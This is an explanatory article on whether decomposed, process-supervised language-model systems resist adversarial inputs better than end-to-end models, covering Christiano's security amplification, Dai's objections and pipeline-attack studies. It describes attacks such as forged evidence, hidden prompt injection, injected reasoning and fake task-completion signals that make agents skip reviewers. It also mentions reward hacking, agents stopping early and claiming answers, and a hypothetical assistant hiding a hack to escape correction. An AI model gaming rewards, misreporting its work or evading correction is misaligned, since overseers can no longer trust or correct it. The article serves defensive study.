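# Are process-based language model systems harder to attack than end-to-end models?

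## What is being compared, and what counts as an attack

A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, based on the text before it. Developers who use one for a task, such as answering a question from a pile of documents, must choose how much of the method to prescribe. They can train a single model on final results without prescribing the steps, which gives an *end-to-end model*. Or they can build the system from steps that a person can understand, and check or train those steps directly, which gives a *process-based system*. Either kind can fail on an input designed to make it fail. Which fails more easily is an open question, and possibly nobody has yet run a test good enough to answer it. A person or a program can inspect readable steps for signs of tampering, but each added step also gives an attacker more text to corrupt.

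### Ought's spectrum

Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, described the contrast in a 2022 post, crediting most of the ideas to the AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato. It placed machine learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. Process-based systems break tasks into parts that people can understand, and their developers supervise the reasoning steps directly. Developers of outcome-based systems (another name for end-to-end models) optimise the whole system together against the final result.

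Question-answering systems can be outcome-based, process-based, or somewhere in between. An outcome-based system is one network that maps questions to answers, with document search trained as part of it. For a process-based system, developers train separate networks to turn a question into search queries, extract relevant passages from the results, and condense long answers into short ones, each using human demonstrations or feedback for that task. WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions using web search, is in between because it keeps these tasks separate but learns to write whatever queries lead to highly rated final answers. Ought expected most real systems to fall somewhere in between as well.

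A system can have separately labelled parts without being process-based. Ought's example is MuZero, an algorithm that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level. It has three networks, one of which looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But training tunes all three jointly for reward, so none of them necessarily does what its label suggests. The same can gradually happen to a system that started out process-based if its developers keep adjusting the parts to raise an overall score, until nobody can interpret a part on its own. One commenter on the post asked whether a general model fine-tuned for a task counts as process-based or end-to-end, and the two definitions do not really answer that.

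Ought preferred process-based systems because they work on long-range tasks, where results arrive too late to train on, and because they have less opportunity to game the measure of their own success. Neither reason concerns an outsider who tampers with the input. A system whose design keeps it honest could still be easy to fool, so resistance to attack needs separate evidence.

### Four arrangements

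The spectrum combines three things that can vary separately: whether the system writes out steps, whether anyone judges those steps, and whether the steps happen in separate model calls. Separating them gives four arrangements, and the results of an experiment on one do not necessarily apply to another.

A *direct-answer model* reads the question and any accompanying material and gives its answer with no written reasoning. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, write the general case as

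$$T, A = \mathcal{M}(x, C),$$

where the model $\mathcal{M}$ takes a prompt $x$ and a context $C$ and produces reasoning $T$ and an answer $A$. For a direct-answer model $T$ is empty.

An *outcome-trained reasoning model* does produce $T$. This written reasoning is its *chain of thought*, and each written result on the way from question to answer is an *intermediate step*. The training signal ignores all of it. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

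$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x, y) = \text{correct}\},$$

that is, 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. This is *outcome supervision*.

A *step-scored model* writes a chain of thought as well, but here something judges each step in the light of the question and the steps before it. The process reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* is the sum of these judgements. For $n$ steps with scores $r_1$ to $r_n$ it is

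$$R_{\text{proc}} = r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_n.$$

This is *process supervision*, and the scores usually come from a *process reward model*, a second model that rates individual steps. (An *outcome reward model* rates only the whole answer.) Developers may use the scores in training and then run the finished model without the scorer. Or they may keep the scorer running and let it choose among several candidate solutions for each question. An attacker who controls only the inputs can try to fool the scorer directly in the second case, but not in the first, where the scorer no longer runs.

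A *pipeline* is a fixed sequence of separate model calls, each doing one part of the task. An *interface* is the point where one call's output becomes the next call's input. Each call sees only what the designer passes to it, so information can be withheld from some calls, which isn't possible when one model reads everything. The calls may use direct-answer models or either kind of reasoning model. A pipeline is process-based only if its steps are supervised, so stringing together prompts to a ready-made model is not enough, even though it divides the task into steps.

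*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) still offers the cleanest separation of writing steps from supervising them. Every model wrote out its reasoning on grade-school arithmetic problems, and the models differed only in what their training judged. The process reward model learned from human annotators, who marked the first step containing a major mistake; earlier steps counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. Final-answer errors were about as common under both kinds of supervision, but correct answers resting on faulty steps were more common when training rewarded only the final answer. The experiment included no attacks, but its design is relevant here. Comparing a direct-answer model with a step-scored one changes both whether the model writes out steps and whether training scores them, so it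 can't show which change made the difference.

### Why reasoning models blur the contrast

In 2022, it was reasonable to picture an outcome-based model as a black box that outputs an answer. Today's reasoning models write pages of steps, but most of their skill may still come from training that rewards final answers.

DeepSeek-R1, an openly released Chinese model, is the best-documented case. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first trained a version named R1-Zero. They used a template that instructed it to reason before answering, and rewarded it only for a correct final answer and the required format. During training, its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew longer even though the reward did not depend on length. An earlier preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*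 (2025), explains that the developers used neither process nor outcome reward models that were learned for the reasoning tasks, because in large-scale training they had seen models learn to raise their scores without doing the task, a failure called reward hacking.

R1-Zero is therefore an almost purely outcome-trained reasoning model. The released R1 is harder to classify. Before its reinforcement learning, the developers fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning, and Uesato and colleagues would count imitation of written reasoning as process-based. R1's label therefore depends on which training stage one looks at.

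Process-based training can also rely on outcome signals. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a method called PRIME that derives step rewards from outcome labels only. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge solely on whether it predicts the correctness of final answers, and the judge gets better at finding faulty steps as a by-product. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines step scores with a check on the final answer, because the step scores alone sometimes favoured fluent but wrong solutions. A label such as "process-supervised" is therefore not very informative unless one knows where the judgements of the steps came from.

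There is a further trap, which is to assume that a written step does any work. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting a chain of thought short and forcing an immediate answer. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after only the first $k$ of $T$ tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, and $p_T$ the probability after all of them. Their measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning, averages the gap between the two over all the cutting points:

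$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A value near zero means that the answer was already settled before the reasoning began. Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with outcome rewards on 40 tasks. The divergence fell during training on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. It rose reliably only where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points. A little supervised fine-tuning on good reasoning beforehand largely fixed the problem. The models were also small and the tasks puzzle-like, so the numbers may not transfer to larger systems. Still, when the reasoning steps have little effect on the answer, an attacker gains little by corrupting them, and reading them is not much help to a defender.

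Some reasoning may not appear as readable text. Fortune (2026) reported in September that part of OpenAI's Astra model's chain of thought is not in natural language, which makes it harder to monitor. OpenAI researchers said the alarm was unwarranted and that they had limited their use of the technique.

### Ten papers, one of them altered

One example can illustrate most of the distinctions. Suppose a user asks a system whether iron supplements reduce tiredness in adults who are not anaemic, and the system answers from ten medical papers. As published, the ten papers together support the answer "no clear benefit". An attacker who wants the system to answer "yes" has altered one of them.

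The pipeline version follows a procedure that Ought sketched for this sort of question. One call makes the question precise. Ten more calls each read one paper and report whether it addresses the question, whether it is a randomised trial, how likely it is to be biased, and what it found. Another call removes the weak studies, and a last one combines the rest into an answer. The end-to-end version is a search agent, a model that looks up and reads documents on its own. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes how developers commonly train such agents on questions with short, checkable answers and reward only the answer, which lets the agents take shortcuts and invent facts along the way.

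| Arrangement | What takes in the altered paper | What the answer is based on | Where an attacker could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-answer model | The one model, together with the question and the other nine papers | The question and all ten papers | The question; a paper |
| Outcome-trained reasoning model | The same | The question, all ten papers and the model's own chain of thought | The question; a paper; the chain of thought, if outsiders can write to it |
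| Step-scored model | The same, plus the process reward model if it runs at answer time and receives the papers | As above, after any selection by step scores | As above, and through them the scorer |
| Pipeline | One of the ten reading calls | The surviving reports on the papers, not the papers themselves | The question; a paper; any interface that outsiders can write to |

The system in each row handles the attacker's one paper differently. In the pipeline, the call that writes the final answer receives only a report on the altered text, so whether the attack succeeds depends on what that report contains.

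### Attack, noise and difficulty

An *adversarial input* is one that someone has chosen or changed to make a system fail. Wang and colleagues use a broader notion of robustness, a model's ability to perform stably when its input varies, which covers accidents as well as attacks. Nobody picks scanning errors for their effect, so it makes sense to measure their average effect. An attacker keeps only the changes that work, so a tester has to look for the worst case. For example, a misprinted dosage in one of the ten papers is normally an accident, but it is an attack if someone selected it from fifty candidates because it flips the answer.

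A hard question also differs from an attack, because a system may get it wrong with no one interfering, for instance when the ten papers honestly disagree. A test meant to measure one can easily end up measuring the other. Two of the mathematical tests in the survey by Wang and colleagues show the difference. MATH-Perturb changes problems so that the original method of solution no longer applies, so a model that fails has met a new and possibly harder problem. CatAttack adds irrelevant remarks to a problem without changing its correct answer. Only the second kind of failure shows that someone can make a model fail a problem it would otherwise have got right. In the case of the ten papers, the correct answer therefore has to stay fixed at what the unaltered papers support. Otherwise, a system that faithfully reports a forged result would count as correct.

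### The threat model and the points of entry

Whether a system is "robust" depends on the attacker. A *threat model* is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have.

In the running example, the attacker wants the specific answer "yes". Other attackers might settle for any wrong answer or no answer at all, or might want the system to produce material it should refuse. Attackers also differ in what they know. A *white-box attack* uses access to the model's internals, such as its weights, while a *black-box attack* can only send inputs and read outputs. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the particular system or defence. For example, an attacker who knows that the pipeline discards non-randomised studies will make the forged paper a randomised trial. The attacker here can change the text of one paper, but not the question or the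 other nine papers. The attacker's budget might be a single attempt, or a thousand trials on a private copy of the system. A result under one set of these conditions can easily reverse under another, so a fair comparison has to keep them the same across arrangements.

An attacker can enter at three points. The first is *the question*, where the attacker is the user or controls what the user types, as in CatAttack. The second is *a document* that an innocent user asks the system to read. The attacker can falsify its content, for instance by changing the result of a trial, which might also deceive a careful human reader. According to Wang and colleagues, Song and colleagues found simple edits to facts ineffective against reasoning models, so they surrounded the false facts with ready-made reasoning. The attacker can also use *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in the document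 to override what the user asked. A human reader would find a command in the middle of a methods section odd and ignore it.

An attacker who enters through *an intermediate step* writes directly into the system's own working. This requires access that the other routes do not, such as a service that lets a caller supply the beginning of the model's reasoning, or a pipeline that stores its reports where an outsider can edit them. If a reading call produces a false report because the paper was false, the attacker entered through the document and the error then spread. Studies of "corrupted reasoning" often insert the error by hand, which shows what happens once a bad step is in place but not how often an attacker with access only to a document could put it there. The boundary is less clear when an attacker disguises a prompt as reasoning. In another case from the survey, Cui and colleagues found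 that feeding DeepSeek-R1 a thinking process along with the prompt could stop it from giving any final answer.

### Three measures

Take a test set of $N$ items. Item $i$ has an input $x_i$ (here, a question with its ten papers) and a correct answer $y_i$, and $f(x_i)$ is the answer the system gives. Let $\mathcal{A}_i$ be the altered versions of $x_i$ that the attacker tried, all within the threat model. *Clean accuracy* is the share of items that the system answers correctly with no attack:

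$$\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i) = y_i\}.$$

*Robust accuracy* is the share that it still answers correctly under every attack tried:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{rob}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ f(x') = y_i \ \text{for all}\ x' \in \mathcal{A}_i\}.$$

*Attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of test items, on which the attacker's goal is met. With $M$ of them,

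$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{\text{goal met on } j\}.$$

The choice of $M$ and of the goal matters a good deal. For example, a system might be asked 100 medical questions, each with ten papers and a correct answer of yes, no or unclear, and get 80 right. The attacker tries five alterations of one paper for each question, and 60 answers stay right through all five. Clean accuracy is then 80% and robust accuracy 60%. The attack's success rate in this same experiment depends on how success is counted. If any wrong answer counts, the attacker has succeeded on 20 of the 80 questions the system originally got right, a rate of 25%. If only the attacker's chosen answer counts, and it appeared for 8 of those 20, the rate is 10%. If attempts are counted instead of questions, and 30 of the 400 attempts on those 80 questions produced a wrong answer, the rate is 7.5%.

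None of the three measures assesses the intermediate steps. Uesato and colleagues used a separate measure for this, trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step. An altered paper could raise trace error by introducing a false finding into the chain of thought or a reading call's report, without changing the final answer or the robust accuracy.

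## The case that decomposed reasoning is harder to attack

In the iron-supplement example, only one call in the pipeline reads the forged paper. The attacker's text has to mislead that call, the resulting report has to survive the removal of weak studies, and the report then has to outweigh nine honest ones. If each of these is a real obstacle, the chance that one piece of text overcomes all three can be very small.

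### When the odds multiply

Suppose an attack gets past any one step with probability $p = 0.02$, and getting past one step makes it no more likely to get past the next. An attack that must beat three steps in a row succeeds with probability

$$p^3 = 0.02^3 = 0.000008,$$

or 8 times in a million. A designer can also give the same job to three calls and accept the majority answer. The attack must then fool at least two of them, which happens with probability

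$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 0.001176 + 0.000008 \approx 0.12\%.$$

These figures depend heavily on the steps failing independently. The 2% might come from randomness in the model, so that any given text fools it on one run in fifty, or from the texts, with one in fifty fooling it every time. In the second case, three copies of the model all fail on the same text, so the extra copies add no protection. An attacker who can try fifty different texts has a good chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it.

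| What the attack must beat | Success on one attempt | At least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 2% | 64% |
| All of three independent steps | 0.0008% | 0.04% |
| A majority of three independent steps | 0.12% | 6% |
| Three steps that share one weakness | 2% | 64% |

The arithmetic also assumes that every step stands in the attacker's way; some attacks need only one step to fail.

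### Random errors and chosen inputs

Paul Christiano divided the problem in two in 2016. *Reliability amplification* means combining agents (people or models) that occasionally fail at random into a group that fails less often. *Security amplification* means combining agents that fail on particular inputs into a group for which such inputs are harder to find. He illustrates the difference with copies of himself. If each copy has a tiny chance of going wrong on any given day, a large group will rarely contain more than one bad member. But if a clever argument would persuade one copy to sabotage the group, it would also persuade ten copies if all of them saw it.

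Decomposition makes reliability amplification necessary, because a task split among ten calls that each fail 1% of the time fails nearly 10% of the time if every call matters. Christiano proposed having three agents discuss a decision, each propose an action, and vote on which proposals they approve of. If each agent is bad with a small probability $\varepsilon$, two are bad with a probability of order $\varepsilon^2$. The difficult case is one bad agent among three, where the other two must recognise each other's good proposals and may fail to if there are many acceptable answers. With 99 good answers and one bad one, all equally likely, agents that can't agree on which answers are good will still choose the bad one 1% of the time. A bad agent much cleverer than the others could also steer the vote.

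Voting works far better when each step has one right answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the MAKER system on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. MAKER used a separate agent for every move. Each agent received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. For each move, MAKER sampled answers from a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, until one answer led every other by $k$ votes.

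Let $q$ be the probability that a single answer is correct. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the vote picks the right one with probability

$$P(\text{step correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^k}.$$

The model's error rate was roughly one in a thousand, so $q \approx 0.999$. Without voting ($k = 1$), the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. Requiring a two-vote lead raises it to about 35%, and a three-vote lead raises it to about 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a three-vote lead, and the system finished without an error.

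Even with nobody interfering, the errors were not fully independent. A few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded answers that were too long or wrongly formatted, on the theory that these were signs the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This barely lowered the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

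An attacker would try to create more moves like these. If $q$ falls below one half on some step, voting makes a correct result less likely. At $q = 0.4$, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a correct result from 40% to 23%, and requiring a larger lead lowers it further. MAKER did not have this problem because its prompts contained no text from outsiders and its designers had supplied a correct strategy. Meyerson and colleagues argue that narrow steps should also make agents easier to isolate and audit, and harder to involve in harmful plans. That is plausible, but their experiment measured errors without an attacker.

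The mathematical theory of such systems has a similar limit. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, treat a task as a set of linked true-or-false claims, which some agents hold and others check. They prove results about how many claims remain unresolved when agents abstain, checks return nothing or messages get lost. They also show how extra cross-checks can resolve small groups of claims that would otherwise remain unresolved. But they assume that every message that arrives is correct, and they explicitly exclude confidently wrong messages and failures that occur together. A successful forgery produces a confidently wrong message, and if several agents read it, their failures occur together.

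### Security amplification

Christiano measured the security of a policy (a rule for choosing what to do with each input) by the effort it takes to find an input that makes the policy misbehave. The aim is to build a more secure policy by using the original many times, so a policy that responds in a second might be turned into one that can take a day. Each round of this process should multiply the attacker's work. If each round doubles the work, ten rounds make an attack 1,024 times as hard, whereas ten rounds that each add only the original amount make it 11 times as hard.

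A day per answer is too slow to use, and the computation needed would grow exponentially if each round were built directly on the last. To avoid this, developers would train a new model after each round to reproduce the group's behaviour quickly, a step called *distillation*. The sequence starts with a careful human. A model trained to imitate that person inherits the person's weaknesses, a group of copies of the model has fewer of them, a second model learns from the group, and so on. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) develops the same kind of loop into a training method called Iterated Amplification, which builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. The paper proposes the method for tasks that are too complicated for a person to judge directly, rather than for defending against hostile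 input.

Christiano attached two conditions to the security version. First, the starting policy must already be fairly secure, since a group can't do much with members that fail on a large share of ordinary inputs. Second, the loop removes only weaknesses that came from the human, so weaknesses that training introduces need a separate remedy. The second condition is important for language models because an attack may exploit a quirk of training that no human reader shares.

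### Meta-execution

*Meta-execution* was Christiano's proposal for what the group should do in each round. Messages are pieces of text that can contain pointers to other messages or to agents. The input becomes a tree of messages, and an agent first sees only the top one. It can follow a pointer to see another part of the tree, create a new agent, or send a message to an agent and read the answer. When it finishes, it replies to whoever asked. Looking at something or sending a message uses part of a fixed budget, and an agent that asks for help must give the helper some of its own budget. Agents cannot change existing messages.

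In the iron-supplement case, the top message might be "Does [treatment] reduce [symptom] in [group], according to [papers]?", where the brackets stand for pointers. The first agent asks what the fourth paper found. A second agent splits that paper into sections and asks other agents about each one, and one of those agents might see only a single sentence on how the researchers assigned patients to groups. The agent that weighs up the ten papers learns that the fourth was a randomised trial and reported a benefit, without reading any of its prose. No agent handles an input as complex as the original question together with ten papers.

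Each agent therefore sees messages that other agents wrote, except for the agents that read small pieces of the raw input. The attacker influences these messages, but so do the agents, which try to avoid producing anything that they or their copies would handle badly. Christiano hoped that the attacker would need extra work to overcome the agents' influence. He tried the idea on three hypothetical weaknesses.

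Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. Under meta-execution, separate agents could each read one word, and others could combine the meanings without seeing the words together. The attacker would then have to make the agents produce the phrase themselves, which is harder if the agents choose their wording partly at random. This protects the system even if nobody knows what the phrase is.

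An argument that is more persuasive than it should be is harder to deal with, because somebody eventually has to evaluate it. The agents could check whether each conclusion follows from its premises, and then whether the whole sequence of judgements ought to convince anyone. A sufficiently good false argument might pass this check, the check on that check, and so on indefinitely. If such an argument exists, attacking the system is at most as hard as finding it, however many rounds of checking are added. Christiano was unsure whether to call such an argument an attack, since people would still find it convincing after careful reflection.

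The last weakness is a gut reaction that an agent can't break down into reasons. He suggested asking the same question in many slightly different forms and treating the reaction as one piece of evidence among several. Meyerson and colleagues similarly suggest rewording a prompt to keep repeated answers from sharing an error.

### Why simple queries might be safe

Splitting a question into pieces helps only if the pieces are safer than the whole. Christiano's argument for this needs a measure of complexity. Imagine that a person generates queries at random by many different methods, none of them deliberately malicious, and let $\mu(Q)$ be the probability of getting query $Q$. Its complexity is

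$$k(Q) = -\log_2 \mu(Q),$$

so a query that turns up once in a thousand tries has a complexity of about 10 bits.

Half of the time, the person uses a particular method: generate some other query, then pick one of the subqueries that come up in answering it. If each query has $N$ subqueries, and $Q_1, Q_2, \ldots$ are all the queries that lead to the subquery $Q'$, then

$$\mu(Q') > \frac{1}{2N} \sum_i \mu(Q_i).$$

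Suppose that $Q$, the query being answered, accounts for no more than $1/(2N)$ of that sum. Then $\mu(Q') > \mu(Q)$, so the subquery is simpler than the query it came from. In other words, a subquery is simpler if it's hard to guess the original question from it. "When did [event] happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. With 16 subqueries per query, each would have to discard about 5 bits of information about its origin.

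The splitting stops at queries too simple to divide further. If all of these are simpler than the simplest attack on a single agent, every query an agent faces is safe, and a successful attack on the group must be more complex than an attack on one member. Building groups out of groups should then make even the simplest attack too complex for attackers to produce.

Whether the simplest queries are safe is an empirical question, and Christiano estimated how much work it would take to check. At 30 seconds per query, ten people working full time could generate about two million a year. He guessed that a deliberate search would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling, so testing the equivalent of 100 million random queries seemed feasible. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million queries (about 27 bits) would include no attack on a careful human who knew about the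 known risks. He did not feel safe at $10^{30}$ queries (about 100 bits), and he didn't know where in between the danger would begin. If a language model replaced the human, testers could run the 100 million queries directly, but the result would hold only for that model. Christiano was certain that his definition of complexity was not the right one.

A more basic limit of simplicity is that it doesn't expose forged results. In this scheme, an attack is a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop being honest and cooperative. An instruction hidden in the fourth paper fits that description, and splitting the paper up might well stop it from working. But a forged result can mislead the system even if every agent stays honest and cooperative. "The trial found a benefit" is a very simple message, and an honest agent will pass it on faithfully. To catch the forgery, the system would have to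 compare the paper with other evidence, which other steps may do.

### Ought's argument and the missing premise

Ought prefers process-based systems because it worries that strong optimisation will exploit any gap between results that look good and results that are good. If tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions is the easiest way to get a high score, a sufficiently capable system trained on the score will eventually do it. The developers of a process-based system, by contrast, would have reasons to expect each component to fill its role well. Such a system might even maintain itself. One part would propose changes and give reasons for them, and another would look for errors and reject changes that made the system harder to understand, even if they improved a score.

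This bears on attacks because training a model to win approval is in effect a search for outputs its evaluator rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. Christiano made the same point about human judges, arguing that optimising hard enough for their approval is likely to lead to cases where their judgement is unreasonable. If a developer judges steps on their merits, training pushes the model less towards such cases.

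An outside attacker also searches, but for inputs to the finished system. Ought's argument extends to hostile inputs only if a component that does its job for understandable reasons on ordinary inputs also does it on inputs chosen to make it fail. The way these components are built doesn't guarantee that. A model trained on human demonstrations to extract findings could do so very well on genuine papers but fail completely on a forged one. Still, because each component has an understandable role, a tester can know what it should have produced.

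A commenter on the post doubted that complex processes are easier to make safe. The commenter wrote that both kinds of system can fail catastrophically on adversarially selected inputs, but that such inputs are probably easier to generate automatically, and so to guard against, for a machine-learned system. The commenter was comparing machine-learned systems with a human-written program of thousands of lines, so the argument applies more directly to a pipeline's fixed code than to the models inside it. End-to-end models still have an advantage that Ought did not consider, because testers can attack the whole system at once and train it on the failures.

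### Dai's objections and what Christiano conceded

Christiano had already acknowledged that his method would not remove flaws from the learning process. Wei Dai, who questioned Christiano's proposals in detail, thought that decomposition would also introduce mistakes of its own. Breaking a task into subtasks is much like programming, and programmers make errors even when nobody is trying to deceive them. An attacker could exploit a badly designed split even if every agent handled its own piece perfectly. In the pipeline for the ten papers, an instruction to keep all randomised trials would be such an error if no step checked whether the trials were real.

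Dai also argued that splitting a task into small pieces loses knowledge. A skilled translator can't state everything they know about a language, and uses much of it only when looking at a whole sentence. If no agent is allowed to see the whole sentence, that knowledge is unavailable. Christiano accepted this loss and proposed to keep splitting anyway, which in effect replaces the human with one who can answer only the billion most common queries. He hoped that enough copies of this limited person could still learn what they needed from outside sources, such as dictionaries or human experts.

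Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) extends the objection to understanding what a user wants. People rely on knowledge they can't articulate to notice that a request is ambiguous or that the user would object to some way of carrying it out. A system restricted to small pieces would take requests too literally, often without realising it. Consulting outside experts doesn't solve this, because large pieces of what they say could carry an attack and small pieces leave out too much. In one of Dai's examples, an assistant asked to make money hacks into a bank without knowing that its user would object. Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, which a capable system could probably avoid. It would become a failure of cooperation only if the assistant hid the hack to escape correction. A system can therefore be secure in Christiano's sense and still make serious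 mistakes, which a test based on robust accuracy would count as failures.

The two also disagreed about how strong an attacker the system had to withstand. Christiano would have been satisfied with resistance to any attacker no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could produce. Dai knew of only two ways to secure a computer system, mathematical proof and finding the holes before the attacker does, and he didn't see how limiting the attacker's intelligence would help with either. Testers may miss weaknesses that an AI with different abilities would find. Christiano answered that his method might shrink the set of bad inputs without anyone having to identify them, as in the case of the unknown phrase.

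In a later note on his original proposal, Christiano wrote that the basic approach to security amplification still seemed plausible, but that it was now clear meta-execution could not work on its own. He gave no reason, but he had earlier pointed out that a group of cooperative agents need not be cooperative as a whole. For example, one agent might work out what the user wants while another asks which behaviour would best satisfy those wishes. Neither question looks dangerous, but the group can end up pursuing its own estimate of the user's wishes against the user's attempts to correct it.

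The concession removes the only detailed procedure offered for multiplying an attacker's work, leaving the narrower idea that a step is safer when it never sees the attacker's text. Later researchers have tested that idea with language models. Christiano had proposed a test with people, to see whether a group could make decisions about inputs designed to bring up some simple idea without any member ever encountering that idea. He expected that even if meta-execution worked, it would be hard to tell whether it had made the system more secure.

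## The case that more steps give an attacker more chances

The odds multiply in the defender's favour only if an attack has to get past every step. If the attacker needs just one step to fail, each extra step is another chance. Suppose a system has $n$ steps, and an attack defeats each with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them fails is

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1 - (1-q)^n.$$

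At $q = 2\%$, this comes to 5.9% for 3 steps and 33% for 20.

### When one failure is enough

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, argue that every unchecked interface gives an attacker a separate way in. They describe three common gaps. A model receives text from a web page together with its instructions, and nothing marks which is which. Later calls don't have to follow the plan that an earlier call wrote. And the system recognises a component only by its place in the sequence, so it accepts a reply from whatever answers there.

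When nothing enforces the plan, an attacker can make the system skip the remaining steps instead of defeating them. Bappy and colleagues tested this on a ten-agent pipeline that included a reviewer, a critic and a final validator. In one type of attack, a false signal that the task was complete led the coordinating agent to finish early, so later agents did not run. The pipeline recovered from fewer than 10% of these attacks. Agents also stopped early without being attacked in 56 of 147 recorded benchmark runs that Bappy and colleagues examined. In one of these runs, the agent announced an answer after its first search failed and did not carry out the other five steps of its plan.

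Bappy and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the architecture rather than the model. Their experiment can't fully support this, because they ran three models in the same pipeline and didn't test the attacks on a different arrangement, such as a single model. They also inserted some of the false messages directly into the pipeline, which an outsider who controls only a web page could not do.

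A defender of decomposition can answer that $n$ should count only the steps an attacker can reach. The iron-supplement pipeline makes 13 calls, but only one of them reads the altered paper. Narrower steps may also be harder to fool. If an attack succeeds against a single end-to-end model with probability $Q$, a pipeline with $n$ exposed steps does better whenever

$$q < 1 - (1-Q)^{1/n}.$$

For $Q = 20\%$ and 20 exposed steps, each step would have to fail less than 1.1% of the time, so narrow steps would need to be about 18 times as hard to defeat as the whole model. That would be difficult to achieve, though perhaps not impossible for very simple steps.

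The formula also assumes that the steps fail independently. If any text that fools one step fools them all, the risk stays at 2% however many steps there are. Shared weaknesses therefore limit the risk here, but they seriously weaken a system that relies on voting.

### Copies that fail together

Tian, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, give the standard guarantee for majority voting. If $k$ models each make a yes-or-no decision, their errors are independent, and their average error rate $\bar{e}$ is below one half, then

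$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le \exp\left\{-2k\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \bar{e}\right)^2\right\}.$$

With an error rate of 20%, the bound is 14% for 11 models and 0.01% for 51.

Now suppose that the errors of any two models have correlation $\lambda$, and that every model has the same error rate $e$. The probability that two given models are both wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \lambda\, e(1-e).$$

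At $e = 20\%$, this rises from 4% when $\lambda = 0$ to 20% when $\lambda = 1$. With full correlation, all the models err together, so a group of 51 is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single model.

Repeated calls to one language model come close to this extreme. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers whose correctness was already known. When they sampled the same model repeatedly, the median correlation they estimated was 1.00, and a majority of three samples was hardly better than one. For openly available models from different families the correlation was about 0.6. Li and Hai also derive how often an infinitely large committee would still be wrong, if every member had accuracy $p$ and every pair had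 correlation $\rho$:

$$\varepsilon^{\infty} = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $p = 80\%$ and $\rho = 0.6$ this gives 14%, so infinitely many members would remove less than a third of one member's errors.

Correlation can also be expressed as a loss of votes. If $n$ voters have an average error correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, they are worth about

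$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39 (on a different scale from Li and Hai's), which makes nine votes worth about 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one.

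Two obvious remedies did not help. Asking the judges to reason in writing before they answered raised the correlation to 0.46, so readable steps did not make their mistakes more varied. Rewording the question made almost no difference. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy also did not fix the problem in competition mathematics. These results are evidence against the hope of Christiano, and of Meyerson and colleagues, that rewording would reduce shared errors.

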